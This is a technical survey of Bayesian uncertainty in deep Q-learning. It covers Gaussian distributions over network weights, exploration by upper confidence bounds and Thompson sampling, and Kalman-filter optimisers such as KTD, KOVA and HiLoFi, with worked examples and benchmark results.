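# Gaussian distributions over neural network weights in deep Q-learning, and the uncertainty they produce

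## Action values, uncertainty and a Gaussian over the weights

Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning in which a neural network estimates how much reward an agent can expect after each available action. Ordinary training produces a point estimate, a single set of network weights, which gives one value per action and no indication of how much data supports it. Another approach is to put a Gaussian distribution over the weights, with a mean for each weight and a covariance matrix that contains each weight's variance and the covariance of each pair of weights. Each action value then has a variance as well as a mean. The variance can determine how far a new observation moves the estimate, and it can direct the agent towards actions whose values are still uncertain.

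The idea combines Bayesian work on Q-learning from the 1990s with the deep networks of the 2010s, and it is still immature. In *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) describe deep estimates of value uncertainty in general as brittle and inconsistent across environments.

### Deep Q-learning

A reinforcement learning agent observes a state s (a board position, a screen image), takes an action a, receives a numerical reward r and arrives in a next state s′. Its aim is a high return, the sum of all future rewards, in which a reward k steps away counts only γᵏ times its size. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now is worth about 0.35 today. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the action value or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return after taking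 action a in state s and following some policy from then on. If the policy is the best possible one, the action values satisfy the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state, and E is the average over the randomness in the reward and the transition. The value of an action is the expected sum of the immediate reward and the discounted value of the best next action.

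Q-learning turns this equation into a training rule. The original version keeps a table with one entry per state and action, and after each step the agent moves the corresponding entry slightly towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′). A table is impractical for video games because each entry has to be learned separately and the agent almost never sees the same screen twice. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2013) replaced the table with a convolutional network, the deep Q-network or DQN. The network takes the last four frames, shrunk to 84 × 84 greyscale pixels, and has one output per action, so a single pass gives every action value for the current state.

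Training needs a label for each transition (s, a, r, s′), and no outside teacher supplies one. DQN builds it:

y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

The target y is bootstrapped because it adds the observed reward to the network's own estimate for the next state. The gap δ = y − Q(s, a; θ) is the temporal-difference (TD) error, and gradient descent adjusts the weights θ to reduce δ². Mnih and colleagues noted that these targets depend on the weights, and so change during training, whereas the labels in supervised learning are fixed before training starts.

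DQN uses a replay buffer and a target network to keep this circular process stable. The replay buffer stores past transitions, one million frames in the 2013 experiments, and training draws random batches of 32 from it. Random draws break up the strong correlation between consecutive frames, and each transition can contribute to many updates. The second DQN paper, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015), added the target network, an older copy of the weights that is used to compute targets and refreshed only every C steps. These older weights are the θ⁻ in the formula above. The paper's agent played 49 Atari games with the same architecture and training parameters, and it reached more than 75% of a professional tester's score on 29 of them. Games that require long-term planning, such as Montezuma's Revenge, remained a major difficulty.

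DQN gathers its data with epsilon-greedy exploration. With probability ε the agent takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the one with the highest estimated value. In the 2013 runs, ε fell from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames and stayed there. As *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) explains, a purely greedy agent never tries an action with a low estimate, even if the estimate rests on almost no data. Epsilon-greedy exploration does try such actions, but it also wastes steps on actions that a thousand observations have already shown to be bad, because it ignores how certain the estimates are.

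### Two kinds of uncertainty

An agent can be unsure about an outcome because it has seen too little, or because the outcome is random. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the true action value, which more data would reduce. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in rewards and transitions, which remains however much data the agent collects. Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, give the split an exact form. They start from the average squared gap between the target y and the prediction Q for one state and action, which separates into two terms:

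E[(y − Q)²] = Var(y) + (E[y] − Q)²

Var(y) is the aleatoric part of the error, which even the best possible predictor would make. The rest, the epistemic part, is the squared distance between the true mean and the estimated mean. An agent cannot compute this distance because it does not know the true mean. But if it holds a probability distribution over the true mean, it can compute the expected squared distance, which is the variance of that distribution.

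A TD error on its own mixes missing knowledge with irreducible chance. Suppose an action pays +1 or −1 on the toss of a fair coin and then ends the game. Its value is exactly 0, but a network that has learned this perfectly will still have a TD error of size 1 every time. Exploration researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment in which a novelty-seeking agent stays in front of a source of noise because it mistakes the noise for new information. Carrasco-Davis and colleagues found the same weakness in the common practice of replaying transitions with large TD errors more often. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that some exploration bonuses also conflate the two.

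The same confusion can arise between two probability distributions for an action. The distribution of returns describes the total rewards the agent might collect on different occasions, and the distribution of the value describes what the agent believes about their average. *Exploration via Epistemic Value Estimation* (Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt, 2023) calls the second the epistemic value. It narrows, on average, as data come in, while the spread of returns is a property of the environment and does not change with more data. Distributional reinforcement learning, an extension of DQN, learns the distribution of returns. Its learned variance therefore comes to reflect the aleatoric uncertainty, and a single distributional network does not provide a separate estimate of the epistemic uncertainty.

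The difference matters when the agent uses its uncertainty to choose actions. Two common rules for doing so are upper confidence bounds (UCB) and Thompson sampling. An upper confidence bound is the estimated value plus some multiple of its standard deviation, and the agent takes the action with the highest bound. That action is either good or poorly known, so taking it yields reward or information. In Thompson sampling, the agent draws one plausible value function from its posterior, acts greedily on it for a step or an episode, and then draws again. The probability of choosing an action therefore equals the probability, under the agent's current beliefs, that it is the best.

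Schmitt and colleagues point out that a UCB rule on returns would keep choosing whichever action has the noisiest return. Suppose action A returns 0 or 10 with equal probability, so that its mean and standard deviation are both 5, and action B always returns 6. An upper bound on the *return*, set one standard deviation above the mean, gives A a score of 10 and B a score of 6. More experience doesn't change these scores, so the agent always takes A and gets 1 less per choice on average than it would from B. An upper bound on the *value* instead uses the standard deviation of A's estimated mean, which is about 5/√n after n tries. If the estimate stays near 5, A's bound drops below 6 at around the 26th try, and the agent takes B from then on.

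UCB and Thompson sampling both depend on a variance of about the right size. Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, point out that bounds that are too tight are worse for UCB than bounds that are too loose. If the bounds are too loose, the agent repeats an inferior action more often than it needs to. If they are too tight, it may never try the best action and so never collect the data that would correct the mistake. Thompson sampling has the same problem when the posterior contracts too slowly or too fast.

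Dearden, Friedman and Russell were the first to maintain such distributions in Q-learning, in *Bayesian Q-learning* (1998). For each state and action, they assumed that the return is normally distributed with unknown mean and precision (the inverse of the variance), and they stored in a table four numbers that describe the agent's beliefs about both. The mean is the Q-value, so uncertainty about it is epistemic in the sense above. One of their action rules, Q-value sampling, draws a Q-value for each action from its distribution and chooses the action with the highest value. This is an early form of Thompson sampling for problems with many states.

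Much of the later work responds to two limits of that scheme. First, Dearden and colleagues treated beliefs about different states and actions as independent, though they acknowledged that this was probably false because the Bellman equation links the values. Second, Osband and colleagues observe that the agent cannot keep to a plan because it draws new samples at every step. A distribution over a network's weights addresses the first limit, because all states share the same weights and a belief about one action value is therefore also a belief about others.

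### From squared error to a posterior over weights

The step from DQN to a distribution over weights is shorter than it looks, because the squared TD error already has a probabilistic reading. Suppose that each target y equals the network's value plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance σ². This variance is the observation noise. The probability density of a target is then proportional to exp(−(y − Q)²/2σ²). For independent transitions the densities multiply, so their logarithms add:

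log p(data | θ) = constant − (1/2σ²) · sum of (y − Q(s, a; θ))²

If the noise is Gaussian, the weights that make the data most probable are those that minimise the summed squared error, so DQN can be read as maximum likelihood estimation. Van der Vaart and colleagues present this argument but question its premise, because their statistical tests often reject the hypothesis that real TD errors are Gaussian.

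Maximum likelihood still returns a point estimate. To get a distribution one needs a prior, a statement of how plausible different weights are before any data. The usual choice is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance λ for each weight, independently. Bayes' rule multiplies prior and likelihood,

p(θ | data) ∝ p(data | θ) · p(θ)

and the result is the posterior, the probability distribution over weights after the data have had their say in the likelihood. In logarithms the prior contributes −‖θ‖²/2λ. The peak of the posterior therefore minimises the sum of squared TD errors plus (σ²/λ)·‖θ‖², which is the familiar L2 penalty that keeps weights small. Many practitioners who add this penalty to a Q-network are already computing the peak of a Bayesian posterior and throwing away its width.

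The noise variance σ² affects the width of the distribution over the weights. With no prior, multiplying σ² by 100 doesn't change which weights fit best, because it rescales the whole loss. But it flattens the likelihood around the best fit, and in a linear model it makes the variance of the weights 100 times as large. A Bayesian implementation needs a value for σ², which a DQN implementation does not, and its uncertainty estimates depend directly on that choice.

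If the value is a linear function of known features, the posterior is itself Gaussian and has a closed form. Write X for the matrix with one row of features per observation, y for the column of targets, m₀ for the prior mean, and m and P for the posterior mean and covariance. Osband and colleagues give the standard result:

P = (XᵀX/σ² + I/λ)⁻¹

m = P (Xᵀy/σ² + m₀/λ)

Each observation adds precision in the direction of its features, and directions not covered by any observation keep their prior variance. The targets y appear in the formula for m but not in the one for P, so if σ² is fixed, the variance depends on which states and actions the agent has tried, and large prediction errors do not increase it.

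The exact posterior is harder to compute for a neural network, because the likelihood is a complicated function of all the weights and the calculation requires integrating over them. Methods commonly approximate the posterior by a Gaussian with mean m and covariance P, and differ mainly in how they obtain m and P and update them as transitions arrive. Like the derivation above, they all treat y as an outside measurement, even though the network helped to produce it.

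*Kalman meets Bellman* (Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor, 2020) proposes an objective for value learning that weighs squared TD errors according to the observation noise and penalises changes to the weights according to their current covariance. If the weights have no uncertainty and the noise is the same for every target, this objective reduces to the mean squared error used in ordinary training.

### The variance of an action value

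An agent chooses between actions and has no direct use for a distribution over weights, so the uncertainty has to pass from the weights to the action values. Take the linear case first, Q = w·x, where x holds the features of a state and action. If the weights have mean m and covariance P, then Q has mean m·x, and its deviation from that mean is (w − m)·x. The average of the square of this deviation is

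Var(Q) = xᵀ P x

The result is exact. For a network Q(s, a; θ), the first-order Taylor expansion around the mean weights gives Q(θ) ≈ Q(m) + gᵀ(θ − m), where g is the gradient of the action value with respect to the weights. Backpropagation already computes this gradient during training. The expansion is linear in θ, so the same argument applies with g in place of x:

Var(Q) ≈ gᵀ P g

An uncertain weight adds little to the uncertainty of an action value that hardly responds to it. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor use gᵀPg to predict how widely a target should scatter around the current estimate. For a single transition, the predicted variance is the epistemic term gᵀPg plus the observation noise, which is aleatoric.

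The approximation can be poor when the weights might plausibly move far. The smallest possible deep network is Q = w₁·w₂, with one weight in each of two layers. If the weights are independent and both have mean 3 and variance 0.01, the formula gives a variance of 0.18, and the true variance is 0.1801. If they instead have mean 0 and variance 1, the gradient at the mean is zero, so the formula gives 0, but the true variance is 1. The linear formula can therefore fail completely when the agent knows least, with a wide prior and a network near its starting point.

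Some methods avoid the linear approximation. *Efficient Exploration through Bayesian Deep Q-Networks* (Azizzadenesheli and Anandkumar, 2018) builds on the fact that a DQN's final layer is linear in the features that the lower layers compute. With a Gaussian over only the final layer's weights and the lower layers held fixed, the variance formula is exact again, but it ignores uncertainty about the features. Schmitt and colleagues keep a Gaussian over all the weights. They draw sets of weights from it and run the network with each, so they can measure the spread of the resulting action values without linearising.

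The size of the covariance matrix is another obstacle. The layer dimensions in the 2013 DQN paper imply roughly 680,000 weights, so a full covariance matrix would have about 460 billion entries. Practical methods use approximations with fewer entries. The most drastic is a diagonal matrix, which keeps each weight's variance and sets all covariances between weights to zero.

A value function with two features is enough to show what those links do, and it will serve to compare methods on the same numbers:

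Q = w₁·x₁ + w₂·x₂

Both weights start with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0. An action with features (1, 1) has the value w₁ + w₂, and one with features (1, −1) has the value w₁ − w₂. Each value has mean 0 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, or a standard deviation of about 1.41, so a UCB rule scores the two actions equally. Thompson sampling breaks the tie by drawing the weights from the Gaussian. If it draws w₁ = 0.8 and w₂ = −0.3, the sampled values are 0.5 and 1.1, and the agent takes the second action.

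If the two weights have covariance c and their variances are still 1, the variance is 2 + 2c at (1, 1) and 2 − 2c at (1, −1). With c = −0.5 these are 1 and 3, so the agent is more certain about the value of the first action than the second. A diagonal covariance matrix with the same weight variances would give 2 for both. This case is typical of learning from data, because an observation at (1, 1) gives information only about the sum of the weights, which leaves their errors negatively correlated.

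### Deep Sea and the other benchmarks

Deep Sea is the standard test of whether uncertainty helps an agent explore. In the version that Schmitt and colleagues use, a diver starts in the top left corner of an L × L grid and sinks one row per step, moving either left or right. The diver reaches a treasure at the far right only by moving right at every step, which is one of 2^(L−1) possible action sequences. Each move to the right carries a small penalty, so until the agent finds the treasure, its experience favours moving left. Which of the two actions moves the diver right varies from cell to cell, so the agent cannot succeed by repeating one action. At L = 30 there are about 537 million sequences, and a standard DQN with epsilon-greedy exploration did not solve the task in the 10,000 episodes that Schmitt and colleagues allowed.

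Osband and colleagues analyse a slightly different version, in which the last cell holds either a treasure or a bomb with equal probability. The agent knows everything except what that cell holds and which action moves which way. A purely greedy agent may never learn, since the last cell is worth 0 on average and the trip carries a penalty. An agent that also takes random actions eventually succeeds, but the number of episodes it needs grows as 2ᴺ for a grid of side N. An agent that values only what the next step will teach it stops moving right once it knows the controls in the first cell. An optimistic agent assumes treasure until it has evidence of a bomb, moves right wherever it knows how, and learns the best policy within N episodes. A Thompson sampling agent makes one draw per episode, which includes treasure about half the time, and can expect to need at most 2N episodes.

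Success here requires deep exploration, which means keeping to a plan over many steps to reach an informative state, even when the steps in between are penalized and provide no new information. The agent's uncertainty about the distant chest has to affect the value it assigns to the first move. Other algorithms also fail easily. In *Efficient Exploration via Epistemic-Risk-Seeking Policy Optimization* (2023), a plain actor-critic agent, which learns a policy and a value function side by side, could not get past a depth of about 14 in 100,000 episodes. Deep Sea tests this one ability well, but a small grid with a single hidden reward is weak evidence about performance on ordinary tasks, and most studies add broader benchmarks.

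- bsuite is a collection of 13 small environments in 468 variations, with separate scores for abilities such as memory and exploration; the exploration score covers 62 tasks with rare rewards.
- MinAtar consists of miniature versions of Atari games, cheap enough that van der Vaart and colleagues could repeat each experiment with 50 random seeds.
- Atari means the original console games, 49 of them in the 2015 DQN paper and 57 in the suite that Carrasco-Davis and colleagues use.

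## Updating the weights and their covariance with a Kalman filter

A Kalman filter corrects the current mean and covariance of the network's weights with each new target, then discards the target. The agent therefore doesn't have to recompute its posterior from all past data after every transition, which would take more computation as its history grew. Engineers have used Kalman filters since the 1960s for navigation and for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements. In value learning, the weights replace the object's position and the bootstrapped targets replace the measurements.

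### One update

The filter assumes a state-space model, which has one equation for how the weights change and another for how they produce targets:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + uₜ

yₜ = Q(s, a; θₜ) + nₜ

In the first equation, the weights follow a random walk. At each step they shift by a random amount uₜ, the evolution noise, which has mean 0 and covariance matrix U. In the second equation, each target is the action value plus observation noise nₜ, which has variance σ². If U is zero, the right weights are unknown but fixed. A positive U allows them to drift during training, as they do when the agent's policy improves and the values it has to learn change.

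Let m and P be the current mean and covariance, and let g be the gradient of the action value with respect to the weights, evaluated at m. An update with a target y then goes as follows:

1. P⁻ = P + U. The weights may have moved since the last update, so their covariance grows.
2. δ = y − Q(s, a; m). The innovation δ is the gap between the target and the prediction, which in Q-learning is the TD error.
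3. S = gᵀP⁻g + σ². The innovation variance S is the variance of the action value plus the observation noise.
4. K = P⁻g / S. The Kalman gain K has one entry per weight.
5. The new mean is m + Kδ.
6. The new covariance is P⁻ − S·KKᵀ.

For a linear value function, g is the feature vector x. If U is also zero, these steps reproduce the closed-form posterior exactly, one observation at a time. For a neural network, the same steps are the extended Kalman filter, whose accuracy is limited by the linear approximation behind gᵀPg.

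In the two-feature example, both weights start with mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0. Let U be zero and the observation noise σ² be 1, and suppose a target of 1 arrives for the action with features (1, 1). The prediction is 0, so δ = 1. The action value has variance 2, so S = 2 + 1 = 3 and the gain is 1/3 for each weight. Both means rise to 1/3, and the estimated action value rises to 2/3. The estimate moves two thirds of the way to the target because two thirds of S is uncertainty about the value and the rest is noise. If σ² were 98, each gain would be 1/100 and the estimate would rise only to 1/50.

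Each weight's variance falls to 1 − 3·(1/3)² = 2/3, and the covariance becomes −1/3, because the target measured only the sum of the weights. The table shows the effect on the two action values, along with two possible next steps.

| Data so far | Variance of each weight | Covariance | Variance of value at (1, 1) | Variance of value at (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| One target at (1, 1) | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 | 2 |
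| Two targets at (1, 1) | 3/5 | −2/5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| One target at each | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

A diagonal covariance would lose this distinction. If the filter deleted the off-diagonal −1/3 after the first target, both values would have variance 4/3. That is twice the correct variance for the action the agent has tried, and too low for the one it hasn't.

The covariance also changes how later targets affect the weights. Suppose the second target is 1 for an action with features (1, 0), whose value is w₁ alone. Gradient descent would change only w₁, because the value does not depend on w₂. The Kalman gain is 0.4 for w₁ and −0.2 for w₂, so the means move from 1/3 each to 0.6 and 0.2. The mean of w₂ falls because a larger w₁ now accounts for more of the first target.

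### From Gaussian processes to Kalman temporal differences

Geist and Pietquin (2010), in *Kalman Temporal Differences*, observe that most temporal-difference algorithms update the weights by adding the TD error multiplied by a gain. In Q-learning with a neural network, the gain is a learning rate times the gradient. Other algorithms use different gains, and a Kalman filter computes its gain from the current uncertainty.

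Yaakov Engel, Shie Mannor and Ron Meir had already derived such a gain in Gaussian process temporal differences (GPTD), which they introduced in 2003. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over whole functions, and GPTD places one over the value function. With a fixed set of features, Geist and Pietquin note, it reduces to a Gaussian over the weights of a linear model. The observation in GPTD is the reward, not a bootstrapped target. Rearranging the Bellman equation for a fixed policy gives

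r = V(s) − γV(s′) + noise

where V(s) is the expected return from state s. Each reward is then a noisy measurement of a difference between two values. The update is the one above with r in place of y and, in place of g, the difference h = φ(s) − γφ(s′) between the feature vectors φ of the two states.

When applied to action values, the filter can use one transition to correct the values at both steps. Take a step from features (1, 1) to features (1, −1) with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9. The difference is h = (1, 1) − 0.9(1, −1) = (0.1, 1.9), so the reward mainly gives information about w₂. Starting from the same prior, the filter raises the value at (1, 1) to about 0.43 and lowers the value at (1, −1) to about −0.39. It does both because the reward was higher than predicted, which could mean partly that the first value was too low and partly that the second was too high. An update with a bootstrapped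 target would take the second value as given and correct only the first, although the second could still change through shared weights.

GPTD has no evolution noise, so its covariance can only shrink. That suits evaluating a fixed policy, but an agent that is learning to act keeps changing its policy, so old rewards reflect policies it no longer follows. Geist and Pietquin added the random walk to the model in Kalman Temporal Differences (KTD). To handle neural networks and the maximum in the Q-learning target, which has no derivative where two actions tie, they used the unscented Kalman filter, which needs no gradients. It chooses a small set of weight vectors that matches the current mean and covariance, evaluates the value function at each, and computes the required means and covariances from the results.

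When transitions are random, the return from a state s differs from its expected value by a random amount, N(s). The reward is the return from s minus γ times the return from s′, so the noise in the equation above is N(s) − γN(s′). The next transition starts at s′, so its noise also contains N(s′). Consecutive noise terms are therefore correlated, or coloured, which violates the standard Kalman filter's assumption that noise is white, or uncorrelated over time.

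Basic KTD assumes white noise, which is correct if transitions are deterministic. Geist and Pietquin show that it minimises a weighted sum of squared gaps between the two sides of the Bellman equation, and that its estimates are biased when transitions are random. The bias arises because a squared gap includes the variance of the next state's value, which the filter can lower by giving the possible next states values that are too similar.

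Geist and Pietquin's extended version, XKTD, models the correlation with a noise model that Engel, Mannor and Meir proposed in 2005. This makes XKTD equivalent to a least-squares fit of state values to observed returns, which removes the bias. But those returns depend on the policy that produced them, and the noise model links each transition to the one before, so XKTD is unsuited to random draws from a replay buffer. Geist and Pietquin also used the covariance to choose which actions to try during learning, which KTD's deep-learning successor did not.

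### KOVA: separating the target from the prediction

Shirli Di-Castro Shashua and Shie Mannor first combined the extended Kalman filter with deep value learning in 2017, in the Deep Robust Kalman Filter. They aimed to make learning robust to errors in the assumed dynamics. The agent knows only that the transition probabilities lie within some set, and its targets use the worst case in that set. The filter tracks uncertainty about the weights alongside this uncertainty about the transitions. They tested the algorithm on one task with continuous states.

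Their later method, KOVA (Kalman Optimization for Value Approximation), drops the worst case and is a general-purpose optimiser for value networks. They presented it in Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor (2019), *Trust Region Value Optimization using Kalman Filtering*, and revised it in the 2020 paper *Kalman meets Bellman*. KOVA differs from KTD mainly in how it divides up the TD error. KTD puts both of the error's value estimates in the observation function, so both depend on the weights being learned. KOVA puts only the current prediction, Q(s, a; θ), in the observation function and treats the target, r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻), as data. As in DQN, the value in the target comes from a separate, fixed set of weights, θ⁻.

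The filter therefore needs the gradient of only a single action value and doesn't have to differentiate the maximum. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor argue that the noise in the targets can now be treated as white, so transitions no longer have to arrive in order or come from the current policy. This lets KOVA draw a random batch from a replay buffer. For a batch of N transitions, g becomes a matrix with one column per transition and S becomes an N × N matrix. The filter has to invert S, which takes little computation for 32 transitions. But the innovation variance then leaves out any uncertainty about the next state's value, which the network itself estimated.

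Because of the split and the extended filter, KOVA also needs much less computation than KTD. KOVA needs two passes through the network per update. For d weights, KTD needs 2(2d + 1), because it evaluates two states at each of 2d + 1 weight vectors. That would be about 2.7 million passes for the 680,000 weights of the 2013 DQN. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor compared the methods on a 4 × 4 maze with a network of 340 weights. KOVA solved the maze quickly and KTD failed. Training for 5,000 steps took KOVA 577 seconds and KTD 13,716 seconds. KOVA learned from batches of 32 stored transitions, while KTD used one transition per update, so the difference in success isn't due to the filters alone.

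### What the filter minimises

Each KOVA update minimises an objective with two parts, up to the linear approximation of the network. For independent targets it is

L(θ) = ½ · sum of δᵢ²/σᵢ² + ½ (θ − m)ᵀ(P⁻)⁻¹(θ − m)

The first part of KOVA's loss is the squared error, weighted according to the noise of each target, and the second penalises moving the weights away from their current mean. Both this mean and the strength of the penalty in each direction change as data come in, whereas an L2 penalty always pulls the weights towards zero with the same strength.

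When the covariance P⁻ is zero, the Kalman gain is also zero and the weights never change. The filter comes close to unpenalised least squares when its covariance is very large. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor state that the method is equivalent to ordinary training when the weights have no uncertainty, but this holds only if zero covariance means leaving out the penalty.

The penalty gives each weight its own step size. If w₁ has variance 1 and w₂ has variance 0.01, with no covariance and σ² = 1, a target at (1, 1) produces gains of about 0.5 and 0.005. Adam, the standard optimiser for neural networks, also adapts its step for each weight, but it uses a running average of past gradients and does not account for correlations between weights.

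The penalty also acts as a trust region, a limit on how far one update can change the network. In the two-feature example after one target at (1, 1), the penalty is three times as large for moving both weights by the same small amount as for moving them by that amount in opposite directions. Only the first change would alter a value the agent has already measured. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor prove more generally that, under their Gaussian assumptions, the penalty is approximately proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's predictions before and after the update, a standard measure of how much a probability distribution has changed. The penalty therefore restricts changes in predictions more than changes in the weights themselves.

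### Evolution noise and forgetting

Without evolution noise, a Kalman filter gradually stops learning. If the agent in the two-feature example only ever tries the action with features (1, 1), the variance of its value after n targets is 2/(2n + 1). After 100 targets the next one moves the estimate by about 1% of the TD error, and after 10,000 by about 0.01%. This is right if the true value is fixed, but if a better policy then changed it, the estimate would take thousands of targets to adjust.

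KOVA sets the evolution noise in proportion to the current covariance:

U = η/(1 − η) · P

This is the same as dividing the whole covariance by 1 − η before each update, so the weight of old observations decays exponentially. With η = 0.01 and σ² = 1, the variance in the example settles at 0.01. After that, each new target closes 1% of the remaining gap, however long training lasts, so η acts as a minimum learning rate. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor tried values of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 and found that the choice affected how soon the maze agent succeeded.

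Proportional noise inflates uncertainty in every direction, but only new data reduce it again. In the example, the action with features (1, −1) never receives a target. With η = 0.01, the variance of its value grows from 2 to about 5.5 after 100 updates, and to more than 46,000 after 1,000. Control engineers call this wind-up. This is a problem if the variance guides exploration. An upper confidence bound would eventually lead the agent to try that action, but the size of the variance would reflect the number of updates since the last visit rather than evidence of how much the value had changed. When a target did arrive, the filter would move its estimate of the action's value almost all the way to that target.

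### KOVA against Adam

Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor first tested KOVA on a 10 × 10 maze. The agent sees an image of the maze and chooses among four directions. It loses 0.04 for entering a new cell and 0.25 for returning to an old one, and it gains 1 at the exit. An episode fails if the total reward drops below −50. The network has one hidden layer of 100 units and 10,504 weights. The agents differed only in their optimiser. Each trained for 100,000 steps with double Q-learning, a variant of DQN that reduces overestimated values, and drew batches of 32 from a replay buffer. Over eight runs with different random seeds, the agents with KOVA reached a higher success rate than those with Adam, which was tested with three learning-rate settings. KOVA took 29% longer to run.

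All the maze agents explored epsilon-greedily with ε = 0.1. The covariance affected how far each target moved each weight, but it had no direct role in choosing actions. The result therefore supports the Kalman filter as an optimiser, but does not show whether the filter's variances are accurate or would make good exploration bonuses. An optimiser can benefit from a covariance with roughly the right shape even if its overall scale is wrong, because the scale of the observation noise can compensate.

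The second set of experiments used simulated robots in MuJoCo, a physics engine whose standard tasks include making a jointed body run, hop or swim. The actions are continuous, so the agents learn a policy network as well as a value network. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor took three such algorithms, PPO, TRPO and SAC, and replaced Adam with KOVA for the value network only. PPO and TRPO learn from data just collected by the current policy, while SAC learns from a replay buffer. They ran each combination with eight seeds on Swimmer, Hopper, HalfCheetah, Ant and Walker2d, for one or two million steps. KOVA raised the average reward in most environments and left it about the same in the others. It also outperformed ACKTR, which uses curvature information to train both networks, in every environment.

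These performance gains call for caution because KOVA's learning rate and η were chosen separately for each environment and algorithm, while the settings listed for Adam are the same across environments. KOVA's learning rate is an extra factor on the Kalman gain. The filter's equations call for a factor of 1, but in several tasks the best value was 0.1 or 0.01. With a smaller factor, the new mean is no longer the posterior mean under the filter's assumptions. The small best values suggest that the computed covariance was often too large or the assumed noise too small for stable training.

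KOVA also took 44 to 60% longer to run than Adam with PPO and TRPO, and 3.5 to 5.8 times as long with SAC. With SAC on Ant, the running time rose from about 7 hours to about 42. Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor could not explain why the slowdown was so much worse for SAC.

One of their additional experiments relates indirectly to exploration. In Swimmer and HalfCheetah, PPO agents with KOVA had higher-entropy policies, meaning that their actions were more random, and reward rose with entropy across the values of η tested. The authors believe that the added exploration contributed to the higher rewards. But the randomness came from the policy network, which never received the covariance as an input. The authors left sampling from the covariance to future work.

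### Reducing the memory cost

The covariance matrix has d² entries for d weights. For the maze network this is about 110 million numbers, or 0.4 gigabytes at four bytes each. For the 2013 DQN it would be about 1.8 terabytes, and every update would have to change all of it. KOVA avoids inverting the matrix but still has to store it and multiply by it. As approximations for large networks, Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor suggest keeping covariances only between weights in the same layer or applying the filter only to the last layer.

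Using a separate covariance block for each layer saves little memory in the 2013 DQN, because one layer, which connects 2,592 inputs to 256 units, contains about 98% of the weights. Its block alone would have some 440 billion entries, or 96% of the full matrix. To save much more, the block itself needs a simpler structure. It could be built from one matrix for the layer's inputs and another for its outputs, which together would have fewer than 7 million entries. Another option is to filter only the last layer. For a game with four actions, that layer has 1,028 weights, and their full covariance has about a million entries. But this leaves out uncertainty about the features that the earlier layers compute.

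A low-rank covariance is a compromise between these options. It stores uncertainty along a limited number of directions in weight space and sets the variance to zero in all others. With 50 directions, the DQN would need about 34 million numbers. *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) introduces HiLoFi, a filter that uses a full covariance for the last layer and a low-rank one for the hidden layers, and ignores covariances between the two groups. After each update, it keeps only the hidden-layer directions with the largest variance.

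In the two-feature example, after one target at (1, 1), the weights have variance 1 along the direction of their difference and 1/3 along the direction of their sum. A rank-one covariance keeps only the first direction. The variance of the value at (1, −1) correctly stays at 2, but at (1, 1) it drops from 2/3 to 0, so the next target there would have no effect. HiLoFi counters this by adding a small evolution noise when it computes the gain, so the weights can still move in directions that the stored covariance leaves out.

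A covariance with zero variance in some directions does not define an ordinary probability density over the weights. The HiLoFi paper justifies using such a covariance by appealing to the martingale posterior, an approach to Bayesian inference that starts from predictions of future observations instead of a prior and a likelihood. Under this approach, the agent needs a valid distribution for the next observation but does not first need a valid density over the weights. Adding the observation noise to the variance from the weights guarantees a valid predictive distribution, because the total can never be zero, but it does not restore the discarded uncertainty. The paper also bounds the error that a single update adds to the covariance. The bound covers the discarded directions, the omitted correlations between the last layer and the others, and approximations in handling the evolution noise,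 but not the error from linearising the network.

In the experiments in *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making*, the covariance directly affects which actions the agent chooses. Most of the experiments concern contextual bandits, in which an agent sees some features, picks an action and receives an immediate reward, with no later states to plan for. One test uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digit images. The methods performed about equally well when the agent was told the correct label after every guess, but HiLoFi and two related low-rank filters earned the highest total reward over ten runs when it was told only whether its guess was right. Uncertainty was useful in the second case because the agent's guesses determined what it could learn.

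On data from a video recommendation service, where users' behaviour changes over time, HiLoFi had the highest average daily reward and the second-shortest running time. On a set of optimisation problems, in which the agent searches for the maximum of an unknown function, HiLoFi ran faster but found worse solutions than a method that applies Bayesian inference to the last layer and trains repeatedly on stored data.

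The agents in these tests chose actions by a variant of Thompson sampling. They drew a possible reward for each action from the predictive distribution, which includes observation noise, and took the action with the highest draw. An agent that sampled only the weights would become greedy as the posterior narrowed, but these draws stay random even when the agent knows every action's mean reward. With a noise variance of 1, known mean rewards of 0 and 0.5, and independent draws, the agent would choose the worse action 36% of the time. How often this happens in practice depends on the noise variance the user sets.

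All of these tasks also use directly observed rewards or labels, not bootstrapped targets, and the paper lists reinforcement learning as future work. Low-rank filters can scale to larger networks and produce useful uncertainty in bandit problems, but it is still an open question whether they do so when the training targets depend on the network's own predictions.

### A generalised filter for non-Gaussian uncertainty

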